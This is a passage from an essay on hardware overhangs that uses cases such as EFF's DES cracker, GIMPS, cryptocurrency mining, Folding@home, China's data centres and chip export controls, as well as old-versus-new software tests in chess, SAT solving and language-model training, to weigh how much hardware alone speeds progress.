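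The jump was in cost. A 200 MHz Pentium PC tried about a million keys a second, so matching EFF's machine would have taken about 93,000 of them. At $1,000 each, they would have cost $93 million, about 370 times what EFF spent, although the volunteers' PCs had cost the organizers nothing. Hardware whose price-performance doubles every two years would take about 17 years to improve 370-fold. EFF achieved this by designing a chip for a single job, which anyone with the money could have done earlier.

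People had been publishing designs for such machines since 1977, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described one that would cost $20 million and find a key every day. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) gave detailed plans for a $1 million machine that would take three and a half hours on average. Clayton notes that major governments had probably run such machines for years, but no one had publicly admitted to building one. This overhang was unusual because the searchers already had the idea and permission, but lacked a reason to spend the money until EFF supplied one.

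### A record prime on rented graphics cards

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search (GIMPS), a volunteer project founded in 1996, looks for primes that are one less than a power of two. To test a candidate 2ᵖ − 1, a program can start with 4 and repeat the same step p − 2 times. In each step it squares the current number, subtracts 2, and keeps the remainder after dividing by the candidate. The candidate is prime if the last remainder is zero. For 7, which is 2³ − 1, the test takes one step: 4² − 2 is 14, which 7 divides exactly. The steps of a test have to run in order, but different computers can test different candidates.

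In October 2024 GIMPS found 2¹³⁶²⁷⁹⁸⁴¹ − 1, which has 41,024,320 digits and still seems to be the largest known prime. The project had made all 17 of its earlier discoveries on ordinary personal computers. GIMPS (2024) reports that Luke Durant, a former Nvidia employee, found this one with thousands of graphics processors rented in data centres across 17 countries. Popular Science gave the cost in its headline, *Man spent $2 million to find new largest prime number*.

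Durant used a program that Mihai Preda had written in 2017, and GIMPS had offered other software for graphics cards before that. Durant started in October 2023, when cloud companies were rapidly adding graphics processors, and needed about a year.

The discovery ended a gap of almost six years, and the new prime was 65% longer than the previous record. The January 2013 record had 17,425,170 digits, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *GIMPS project discovers largest known prime number*. The December 2018 record, 2⁸²⁵⁸⁹⁹³³ − 1 according to Live Science's *Largest known prime number, spanning 41 million digits, discovered by amateur mathematician*, has about 24.9 million digits. Whether the new prime counts as a jump depends on the baseline. If the record had kept adding digits at its average yearly rate from 2013 to 2018, it would have taken almost 13 years to reach 41 million.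 It took just under six, so the discontinuity against that baseline is about seven years.

Exponential growth is probably a better assumption, because computers improve exponentially. The record grew 1.43-fold between 2013 and 2018, a doubling time of about 11.5 years. The 2024 prime came only about two and a half years ahead of that trend, and it is behind the longer trend since 1996. GIMPS's first find, in November 1996, had 420,921 digits, and the record then doubled about every 3.7 years until 2018. At that pace, it would have passed 70 million digits by October 2024.

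Chance also makes the record a poor measure of hardware. By a standard conjecture, an average of about 1.8 Mersenne primes appear each time the exponent p doubles. About 1.3 should lie between the exponents of the 2018 and 2024 records, with a more than one-in-four chance of none. With different luck, the same machines might have found a much smaller prime, or searched for another year without finding one.

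The growth in the size of record primes also understates the growth in computing. The work of testing every candidate up to a given length grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits, so reaching 41 million digits takes about 13 times as much work as reaching the 2013 record. In 2013, GIMPS had 360,000 processors with a combined peak of 150 trillion calculations a second. In theory, about 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the type that first flagged the new prime, can match that at the precision this work needs, and Durant had thousands of server processors.

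### Bitcoin's changes of hardware

Bitcoin miners compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared ledger. Taylor (2017), in *The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware*, explains that a miner runs a short summary of the block through a hash function, which turns it into a number that looks random. The miner wins if this number is below a threshold. Otherwise the miner changes a counter in the summary and tries again. About every two weeks the system adjusts the threshold so that the miners together find a block roughly every ten minutes.

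Faster machines don't produce more bitcoins, because the system keeps the rate at about one block every ten minutes. At that rate, the original reward of 50 bitcoins a block came to 7,200 a day. In July 2017 miners had 850 billion times as much computing power as at the system's launch but earned 1,800 a day, because the reward had halved twice. The number of attempts, or hashes, shows how quickly people adopt new hardware, but it doesn't measure what the hardware achieves.

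Nobody counts these hashes directly, but Lopp's *What is the Bitcoin Network's Real Hashrate?* explains how to estimate them from the difficulty, a number stored in each block. Finding a block takes, on average, the difficulty times about 4.3 billion hashes. Dividing that by 600 seconds, the target time between blocks, gives the network's approximate speed in hashes per second.

| Date | Network speed (hashes per second) | Main hardware |
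|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 7 million | Ordinary processors |
| May 2010 | About 86 million | Ordinary processors, first graphics card |
| End of 2010 | About 100 billion | Graphics cards |
| Start of January 2013 | About 21 trillion | Graphics cards, some programmable chips |
| June 2013 | 149 trillion | Graphics cards and dedicated chips |
| September 2013 | About 1,000 trillion | Dedicated chips |
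| End of 2013 | About 7,000 trillion | Dedicated chips |
| July 2017 | 6 million trillion | Dedicated chips |
| February 2026 | 1 billion trillion | Dedicated chips |

The move to graphics cards took about eight months. Mining difficulty rose from about 12 in May 2010, when the programmer Laszlo Hanyecz began mining on a card, to about 14,500 at the end of the year, a 1,200-fold increase. Colwell's personal blog gives a similar figure of 130,000%. The cards' speed alone can't account for most of this increase. According to Taylor, the best ordinary processors eventually reached 33 million hashes a second and a $450 graphics card reached 675 million, about 20 times as many. The remaining 60-fold increase must have come mainly from more people and machines. People had good reason to join, as the price of a bitcoin rose from $0.08 in July 2010 to $1 the following April.

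Programmable chips, whose circuits the user can rearrange, followed in June 2011. They used as little as a fifth of the energy but cost more than graphics cards for the same speed, and they had not displaced them by the time chips that could only mine arrived. The first customer received a machine with these chips on 30 January 2013. In June cryptonewz (2013) reported a network speed of 149 trillion hashes a second. By mid-September the speed was near 1,000 trillion, and an analyst quoted in another cryptonewz article (2013) thought people mining with graphics cards were earning practically nothing. So this second transition also took about eight months.

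According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin mining difficulty since the start*, a miner who added no machines during 2013 saw earnings in bitcoins fall by 99.71%, which implies that the network became about 340 times faster. By AI Impacts' measure, this was a small discontinuity, equal to a little over a year of progress at the earlier rate. Network speed had doubled about every three months in 2011 and 2012, so a 340-fold rise would have taken about 26 months at that rate, but it took 12. Growth has since slowed, but the network reached about a billion trillion hashes a second in February 2026, according to *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (Cook, 2026).

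Taylor's prices show how much of the 2013 rise came from better hardware. The machine Avalon delivered in January cost $1,299 and made 66 billion hashes a second, about 34 times the speed per dollar of a good graphics card. Avalon priced its March batch at about $5,500 a machine, which cut the advantage to eightfold, but the batch still sold out almost immediately. Bitcoin's price had risen from about $13 at the start of the year to $229 in early April. A mining machine made more than half of its lifetime earnings in its first three months, so a buyer who waited for a lower price would have missed most of the income.

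The new chips needed no advance in manufacturing. ASICMiner, one of the first companies to make them, used a production process several generations older than the one used for the leading graphics cards, yet its chip was 40 times as energy-efficient. Factories could have produced it years earlier if anybody had wanted it. Once there was demand, ASICMiner had working machines about seven months after its founding in July 2012. Butterfly Labs started taking orders in June 2012 and promised delivery that November, but its chips drew four to eight times the expected power, and it needed almost a year to clear its backlog.

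### How far AI training is similar

Key search speeds up almost in proportion to the hardware used, because a computer can test each key independently. EFF noted that spending twice as much on its machine would make it roughly twice as fast. The method is fixed and each test gives a definite yes or no, so nobody has to experiment to find out whether a larger search will work.

AI training resembles this kind of work only in its basic arithmetic. Matrix multiplication splits easily among thousands of cores, but they have to keep exchanging results. For most of their project, Curtin and Dolske coordinated about 10,000 computers from an old PC with a 28.8-kilobit connection, the speed of a home modem. Sending AlexNet's 60 million weights over that connection once, at four bytes each, would have taken more than 18 hours, and training on several machines means exchanging updates thousands of times.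 The grid calculation that completed the factoring of the 129-digit number is a closer parallel, because it needed one large machine with connected processors. Idle chips in scattered places are much less useful for training than the same number in one building.

Training methods are also unsettled. A company that suddenly has ten times as much hardware can scale up its current method, and this will often give a better model after a single training run. But it might not, as Coates and colleagues found with their largest network. Finding a better method takes a series of experiments, and Sandberg pointed out that each has to wait for the result of the last.

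Inference is more like key search than training is, because copies of a finished model can work on separate questions without exchanging anything. An owner who gets twice as many suitable chips can therefore run about twice as many copies almost immediately. If a large stock of AI chips became available overnight, the number of working copies would probably rise within days. Better models would take at least as long as a training run, and better methods could take much longer. Bitcoin's dedicated chips would not help, because they can compute only one hash function.

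## Idle machines and rationed chips

Since 2020, three large stocks of computing hardware have become available or stood idle for reasons that had little to do with the research they could have been used for. Over much of the same period, the US government has restricted China's access to the best AI chips. Events like these are called natural experiments because outsiders change the supply and researchers can watch what follows. They are weaker than real experiments because no matching group of researchers is kept on the old supply. Only one of the three stocks clearly produced results within months, and its software had been ready for years. Chinese AI developers have stayed within months of American ones despite the restrictions, and people disagree about why.

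### Folding@home in spring 2020

Folding@home is a volunteer project, founded in 2000, that simulates how proteins move. Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* that the project grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in less than three months at the start of the pandemic. At its peak it had about 280,000 graphics cards and 4.8 million processor cores, with an estimated speed of 1.01 exaFLOPS, or about a billion billion operations a second. That was five times the peak speed of Summit, then the fastest conventional supercomputer.

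The estimate is rough because volunteers are anonymous and turn their machines on and off at will. Zimmerman and colleagues counted the devices that took part over three days and assumed a low speed for each. By their estimate, graphics cards supplied about 94% of the total. They also counted each operation on a graphics card as roughly two on an ordinary processor. Without that conversion, the total falls to about 0.53 exaFLOPS, between two and three times Summit's speed. But a good gaming card from 2014 was three times as fast as the card they assumed, so the real figure may have been higher. They estimated that computing power grew around a hundredfold overall, which would take about 13 years if price-performance doubled every two years.

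The work suited scattered machines because it could be divided into large numbers of short simulations, started from different shapes of the protein. Splitting one long simulation among many homes is impractical because its steps have to run in order. Each step calculates the forces on every atom and moves each atom very slightly. A step covers four millionths of a billionth of a second, so simulating a thousandth of a second takes 250 billion steps. To combine the short simulations, the researchers group similar shapes together, count how often the protein moves from one group to another, and use the counts to calculate how much time it spends in each. A volunteer's machine contacts the project's servers only at the start and end of a piece of work, which takes from tens of minutes to a few days.

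The volunteers produced more than 0.1 seconds of simulated movement across 36 sets of simulations, or about three thousandths of a second per set. A typical dataset at the time covered a few millionths of a second. The simulations showed the virus's spike protein opening much wider than it does in laboratory images, which helped explain how antibodies reach parts that look buried in those images. They also revealed more than 50 "cryptic" pockets, places where a drug might attach but which ordinary images miss. Two are on the main protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. Testing these pockets as drug targets still takes laboratory work that extra computers do not speed up.

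A good search method also contributed to the spike result. Zimmerman and colleagues first ran FAST, a program that repeatedly restarts simulations from the most promising shapes, on Microsoft's cloud computers. These runs simulated only about 19 millionths of a second of this spike protein's motion. Folding@home then added more than 50 times as much simulation, starting from shapes that FAST had found, so that the team could reliably estimate how often the spike opens.

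Folding@home was short of volunteers before 2020. The software existed and the machines were already in people's homes, but most owners had no strong reason to join until the pandemic. There is no version of the project that stayed small to compare it with, but with a hundredth of the computing power, a month's simulation would have taken more than eight years. The extra power's effect on discoveries is much harder to judge, because researchers with less of it would probably have concentrated on fewer proteins and might still have found the most useful pockets.

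### The end of Ethereum mining

Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid people to do calculations on graphics cards until 15 September 2022. That day it switched to a system in which people qualify to add blocks of transactions by locking up coins instead. The change, known as the Merge, ended the cards' main source of mining income.

Tom's Hardware's *Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* put the network's speed just before the Merge at around 900 trillion hashes a second. About 9.5 million RTX 3080s, a high-end gaming card, could have supplied this, but many miners used slower cards, so the real number of cards was probably closer to 20 million. By Nvidia's specifications, 9.5 million RTX 3080s can theoretically do as much of the arithmetic used in AI training as about 570,000 H100s. The miners' cards would have been a large reserve of computing power for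 AI if developers could have used them.

Most of the graphics cards that had mined Ethereum stopped mining after the Merge. *The Power of Ethereum's Merge* (2022), a blog post, cites one tracker's estimate that 23% of former Ethereum miners were still mining a month later. The tracker's weekly figures imply that miners had by then switched off the equivalent of about 11 million RTX 3070s.

No one seems to have counted how many cards went into AI work, but the share was probably very small. CoreWeave, the best-known company to move from Ethereum to AI, was running just over 250,000 graphics processors at the end of 2024, according to its March 2025 *Prospectus*. Even if all of them had come from Ethereum mines, they would have been little more than 1% of 20 million. Cryptonewz reported that another miner, Hive, was using some of its Nvidia A40s in a cloud-computing trial shortly before the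 Merge. But the A40 is a data-centre card with 48 gigabytes of memory, far more than a gaming card.

One problem with mining cards was that they had too little memory for large language models. A model with 175 billion weights, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, takes up 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Five H100s with 80 gigabytes each can hold it, but it would take 35 RTX 3080s with 10 gigabytes each. Those 35 cards would also have to exchange data constantly, and miners had little reason to pay for fast connections. They often attached each card through a single lane that carried about one gigabyte a second, while H100s in the same server can exchange hundreds. Some cards were also in poor condition. Semafor's *AI bellwether CoreWeave holds firm on rapid data center buildout* describes dusty mining sites that left them caked in dirt.

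Demand was also low, because few people wanted to run language models before ChatGPT came out, eleven weeks after the Merge. Image generation was an exception. Stable Diffusion, a free program released in August 2022, could run on one gaming card, and some former mining cards probably ended up in its users' computers.

The Merge is also poorly suited to a before-and-after comparison, because its developers had announced it years in advance. PC Gamer's *Reasons to be cheerful* reported that many graphics cards had already halved in price during 2022, partly because miners had stopped buying new cards and started selling old ones. Cryptocurrency prices also collapsed that year. Even if AI work on gaming cards had risen sharply in 2023, it would have been hard to tell whether cheap cards or ChatGPT had caused it.

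### CoreWeave's new chips

CoreWeave looks like an exception, since it began in 2017 as an Ethereum mining company and became one of the largest providers of computing power for AI. Old mining cards helped it enter the cloud business. It started offering cloud computing in 2019 with its large stock of graphics processors, after an earlier fall in cryptocurrency prices, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the company hosted by Azizisearch.

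CoreWeave's AI business, however, grew on data-centre chips that it bought new. Summify's *A100 GPU*, a podcast summary, records that CoreWeave bought A100s, the predecessor of the H100, and donated them to a group connected with EleutherAI, an open research collective, to learn how to use graphics processors for neural networks. It invested heavily in H100s in the summer of 2022, before the Merge. Runtime's *How CoreWeave went all in on Nvidia to take on Big Cloud* adds that a partnership with Nvidia helped CoreWeave get scarce AI chips just as mining ended.

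CoreWeave's old mining cards are very unlikely to have earned much of its $229 million revenue in 2023, after Ethereum mining had ended. The Block's *CoreWeave previously mined Ethereum* (2025) reports that mining brought in $9.7 million of the company's $15.8 million revenue in 2022. CoreWeave also raised $12.9 billion in debt commitments by the end of 2024 to expand, which it would hardly have needed to reuse old equipment. Its prospectus estimates that a single cluster of 32,000 chips may need about 600 miles of fiber-optic cable and 80,000 connections. Even in such clusters, AI programs typically get only 35% to 45% of the chips' theoretical speed.

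AI companies found Bitcoin miners' buildings and electricity supplies more useful than their machines, which can only compute hashes. In June 2024, CoreWeave signed a 12-year contract with Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner, for 200 megawatts of power capacity. By February 2025, the two had expanded this to about 590 megawatts at six sites. An analyst in Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific* (2025) said buyers could get "power and size" only from miners. CoreWeave's history doesn't show how fast AI clouds would have grown without cryptocurrency.

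### China's underused data centres

In 2022 the Chinese government launched a project called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which encouraged companies and local governments to build data centres in western regions, where energy is cheap, to serve customers in the east. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), the industry ministry then licensed at least 7,000 computing centres. State investment in them rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, but four people told Reuters that the centres were using only about 20% to 30% of their capacity. Developers and officials cancelled more than 100 projects in the 18 months before the report, compared with 11 in 2023.

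The glut was already visible in 2024. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) blamed it on mismatched graphics processors as well as weak demand. It cited official figures that China had 26% of the world's computing power, and a government research report that found CPU use in privately held servers was below 5%. Because AI runs mostly on other chips, the CPU figure is weaker evidence about AI than Reuters' estimate, even though that estimate comes from only four unnamed people.

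These projects mainly lacked customers. Investors and local governments expected state bodies to buy the computing power, and tended to build without finding out what anyone needed. The central planning agency has since begun to require a purchase agreement and a minimum level of use before it approves new projects.

The centres also lacked links and software. The government wanted data to reach users within 20 milliseconds by 2025, but many remote centres missed this target. This rules them out for uses such as high-speed financial trading, but it matters much less for training, where chips exchange data mainly with one another. Mixed hardware is a more serious obstacle to training, because many centres combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones, such as Huawei's Ascend, that need different software. The government plans a national cloud service that would hide these differences from customers,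 with standard connections across the country by 2028, but some analysts doubt it will work.

While these centres stood largely unused, Chinese AI developers were short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Small centres with mixed chips were little help to such companies, so a country's total computing power greatly overstates how much is available for training.

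The surplus may still prove useful. Sixth Tone compares it to "dark fiber", the optical cable that telephone companies laid before there was traffic to fill it, and reports that a new centre in Zhengzhou was giving local technology companies free computing vouchers. Chinese AI models improved quickly in 2024 and 2025, and it is impossible to rule out that the extra centres helped a little, because nobody can observe how the models would have developed without them. But there was no visible jump to match a tenfold rise in state investment.

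### Chips withheld from China

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department banned the export to China of chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded by making the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with nearly the same raw speed but slower links to other chips. Chinese companies could buy these until the department tightened the rule a year later.

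DeepSeek also had a stockpile. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s in 2021, before the controls began. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H800s and the slower H20s that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed this number.

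DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, explains how the company worked around the slow links. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion weights, divided into many groups called experts, but uses only 37 billion weights for each fragment of text. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but increases the traffic between chips, because the experts are on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers therefore set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, and arranged the work so that data moved while the other units calculated. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves time and memory.

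The report puts the training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks on 2,048 chips. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million. That figure astonished many people in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a version of V3 with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000. Both figures cover only the final training runs and leave out the earlier experiments, the staff and the price of buying the chips, so they don't show that someone with $6 million could have started a rival to OpenAI.

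They don't necessarily show an unusual breakthrough in efficiency either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that month that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older and cost about what normal improvement in methods would predict. Amodei supports export controls and competes with DeepSeek, but his argument suggests the right test, which is to compare V3's cost with that of an equally good American model of the same date.

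### The gap in late 2026

Four years after the controls began, the best open Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap for models whose weights anyone can download. For each one, he found the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of many tests and counted the days between the two releases.

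| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Lag when the weights came out (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | United States | 175 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on this index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 more days had passed. The leading closed model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

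For judging export controls, the date the model was ready matters more than the date its weights were released. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, was already using the model through Moonshot's online service on 23 October, when the lag was 52 days. Using the weights' release date therefore overstates the lag, but using the public release dates of American models may understate it by more. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier than those releases suggest.

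Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to do well on published questions.

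The sources also disagree about the trend. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that it was widest a month earlier, when DeepSeek released V3. It put the gap at 9.8 months then and at 2 to 3.5 months later. Part of this disagreement may reflect how much R1's extra training improved V3. If so, that extra training, which cost $294,000, closed several months of the gap, at least on tests where reasoning helps. A single release can move these measures so much that they can't show whether the controls were gradually taking effect.

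Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells and also makes its own, but on 3 December its open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as Moonshot's. Access to chips isn't enough to put a developer near the front. But this doesn't show that the controls failed, because Amazon and Moonshot differ in many other ways, including how much effort each puts into open models.

### Why the gap stayed small

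One explanation is that scarcity pushed Chinese companies to develop efficient methods. V3's handling of slow links fits this well, since a company with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do that work. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's improvement to original changes in the model's design and training. But efficient methods don't explain a lasting advantage as well, because DeepSeek and others publish many of theirs, and American companies can use them on more chips.

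Chinese companies may also have used more of the restricted chips than the rules suggest, by smuggling them in or renting them abroad. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that new US rules will stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres in Southeast Asia. If analysts are right that the rules will send a noticeable number of chips back to the United States, where rents were already falling, Chinese companies must have been renting a good many. In that case, the hardware gap was smaller than a count of chips inside China would suggest. Smuggling is harder to measure because smugglers hide it.

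The remaining explanation is that Chinese developers learned from American models. In a technique called distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. DeepSeek's report on R1 compares two ways of training a model with 32 billion weights. The model solved 47% of the problems on a hard mathematics test after training by trial and error, and about 73% after training on examples that R1 had produced. DeepSeek used its own model as the teacher, so the result doesn't show whether Chinese developers copied American models, but it does show how easily a follower can pick up what a leader has learned.

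American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, by the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), says the accusations grew louder in the late summer of 2026. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and Chinese companies then released no major flagship model for two months, which many people took as a confession. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October despite the defences, and the commentator calls it a clear counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The release is some evidence against the strongest version of that claim, but Moonshot could have collected answers before the defences improved, or found ways around them, and outsiders can't inspect its training data.

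These explanations are compatible, and the gap alone can't distinguish between them because all three predict a Chinese industry that stays fairly close behind. The gap also doesn't show how far the controls set China back, because there is no Chinese AI industry free of them to compare against. If Chinese companies would have drawn level without the controls, the controls may account for the whole three months. If the companies would have been ahead, the effect was larger, and if they would have been three months behind anyway, the controls made no difference to the best model's score.

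A company with few chips can concentrate them on training one strong model, but then lack the hardware to run it for many customers. Controls are therefore likely to reduce the amount of AI work done in China, perhaps sharply, even if the scores of the best models don't show it.

Export controls are also an imperfect guide to a pause. Chinese developers had thousands of chips throughout, and they could study the products of leading developers abroad and see from their successes what was possible. Under a worldwide pause, there would be no one ahead to learn from. The controls show that developers can make considerable progress with restricted hardware, but it is uncertain how much of that progress they could have made alone. The rules on remote access may soon provide better evidence. If rented chips were an important reason for Chinese progress, the gap with the leaders should widen as Chinese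 companies release models they trained without those chips.

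## Old software on new hardware, and the reverse

Researchers can test what hardware contributes more cleanly with computer programs than with natural experiments, because they can run old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones. In chess and logic problems, better software contributed about as much as better hardware, or somewhat more, and some of the gain required both. Similarly, the most important improvement in language model methods helps developers with a lot of compute far more than those with little.

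### The two-way test

A full test runs both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines, giving four combinations. The old program on the old machine is the starting point, and the new program on the new machine is the end point. The two mixed combinations show how much improvement the new software and the new hardware would each have produced alone.

Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for such a test. He noted that programmers write for the machines they have, so a new program may be better in general or only better at using a big computer. He therefore proposed two matches, one at the old machine's level and one at the new machine's.

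Suppose the new program can beat the old one with 1% of the old machine's power, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new machine's power to match the new one. The software has then improved a hundredfold at the job the old program was written for, and ten-thousandfold at the job people want done now. The extra factor of a hundred comes from adapting software to bigger computers.

### A world champion's strength on a 1990s PC

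In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how early an ordinary computer running modern software could have done the same. Hippke had Stockfish 8, a leading chess program from 2016, play thousands of games against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs. Stockfish still reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at 68 million instructions a second, slightly fewer than the 70 million that a 486 desktop PC from 1994 could run.

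Instructions per second are only a rough guide to chess speed, so *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) used measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on real PCs. This moved the date to 1997. Programs of the time did not reach that level on ordinary PCs until around 2006.

The exact year is uncertain. By Hippke's own figures, a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 examines about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds allowed for a move, enough for a rating near 2,980. Ratings from games between programs also don't match human ratings exactly. But it is fairly safe to conclude that ordinary PCs were powerful enough roughly a decade before anyone had the software, which is a hardware overhang in Shulman and Sandberg's original sense.

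A PC owner in 1997 could have run Stockfish but would have struggled to develop it. Its developers evaluate changes by playing thousands of fast games, which would have taken far longer on the computers of the time. Some of the improvement attributed to software in the test therefore depended on later hardware.

Hippke also found that extra compute helps a program less when it already has a lot. Roughly doubling the number of positions Stockfish searched per move raised its rating by 335 points when it started from 4,300 positions, but by only 14 points when it started from 8.7 million.

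Testing old software on new hardware was harder than the reverse. In Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), the 1990s program Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so Hippke could not measure the size of the gap. He instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one, but good PC processors had become only about eight times faster in those years.

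Eight times the computing power gave Stockfish 3 another 189 rating points. The whole gap was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests, which exaggerate differences because they pit Stockfish only against itself. Hardware therefore explains 30% to 50% of the progress. The split is similar when counted in doublings of computing power, with five from software and three from hardware. Hippke tested only very fast games but expected similar results from longer ones.

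These results agree fairly well with Katja Grace's 2013 survey, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which collected performance records from fields including games, factoring and machine learning. Grace concluded that better algorithms had typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware. For chess, the records were noisy but consistent with an even split. Some of the other examples were well known because their software had improved so much, so the survey probably overstated the contribution of algorithms.

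### Twenty years of logic solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran all four combinations of old and new software and hardware on a different task. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a set of logical conditions true together. For "A or B" and "not A or not B", one answer is to make A true and B false. Engineers use solvers for jobs such as checking chip designs. Real problems can have many thousands of conditions.

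Fichte and colleagues used a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server from 2019. They gave each solver 15 minutes and the same modest amount of memory for each of 200 problems.

| Solver | Problems solved on the 1999 machine | Problems solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
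| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers solved 94 problems on the old machine, and the old solvers solved 80 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. However, the two teams tied at 124 when counting every problem that at least one member solved.

The averages also show how much hardware and software depend on each other. Old solvers on the old machine solved 53 problems. New hardware alone added 27 and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the total gain therefore came from combining them. The exact share depends on the choice of problems and the time limit, but any attempt to divide the credit between hardware and software must account for gains that required both.

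The old solvers also differed greatly in how much they gained from a sudden increase in computing power. Twenty years of hardware progress let siege solve 56 more problems, but Grasp only three more. Of the three new solvers, MapleSat19, which won a major competition in 2019, did best on the new machine but worst on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware.

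The near tie depends on which solvers count as old. All three old solvers already used the main modern technique, recording the cause of each dead end as a new condition so that the solver doesn't repeat the mistake. Satz, a 1998 solver without this technique, solved seven problems on the old machine and only nine on the new one. If the old team had consisted of solvers like satz, the new solvers on the old machine would have won easily.

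### Improvements that grow with scale

Nobody can run today's largest language models on the hardware of 2012, so researchers measure progress by how much less compute a new method needs to match an old one. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that this gain was about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

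The researchers began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, and swapped its modern parts for older ones. Most of the modern parts each saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from the Transformer design itself, predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but all the changes together saved 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for better data, networks made of many specialized parts, and better ways of splitting text raised the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

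Scale explains most of the gap. Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, the leading design was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. To match the Transformer, the LSTM needed about eight times as much compute at one level of performance and 29 times as much at a better level.

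This happens when a model's avoidable error falls as a power of the compute C, and falls faster for the new method. If the old method's error is proportional to C^(−α) and the new method's to C^(−β), then

compute saved by the new method ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents α and β are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If β is a third larger than α, the saving grows as the fourth root of compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes it 5.6 times larger. Such an improvement is called scale-dependent.

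Gundlach and colleagues found one more. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan published a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2022 a Google DeepMind team showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers should increase both equally. The old rule wastes little compute on small models but more and more on large ones. At the scale of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the estimated savings were:

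| Change | Compute saved | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| From the 2020 budget rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other changes | 2.6-fold | No |
| Total | About 3,360-fold | |

On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The 22,000-fold estimate is still 6.5 times as large as that total. Better data and smaller inventions may account for the difference.

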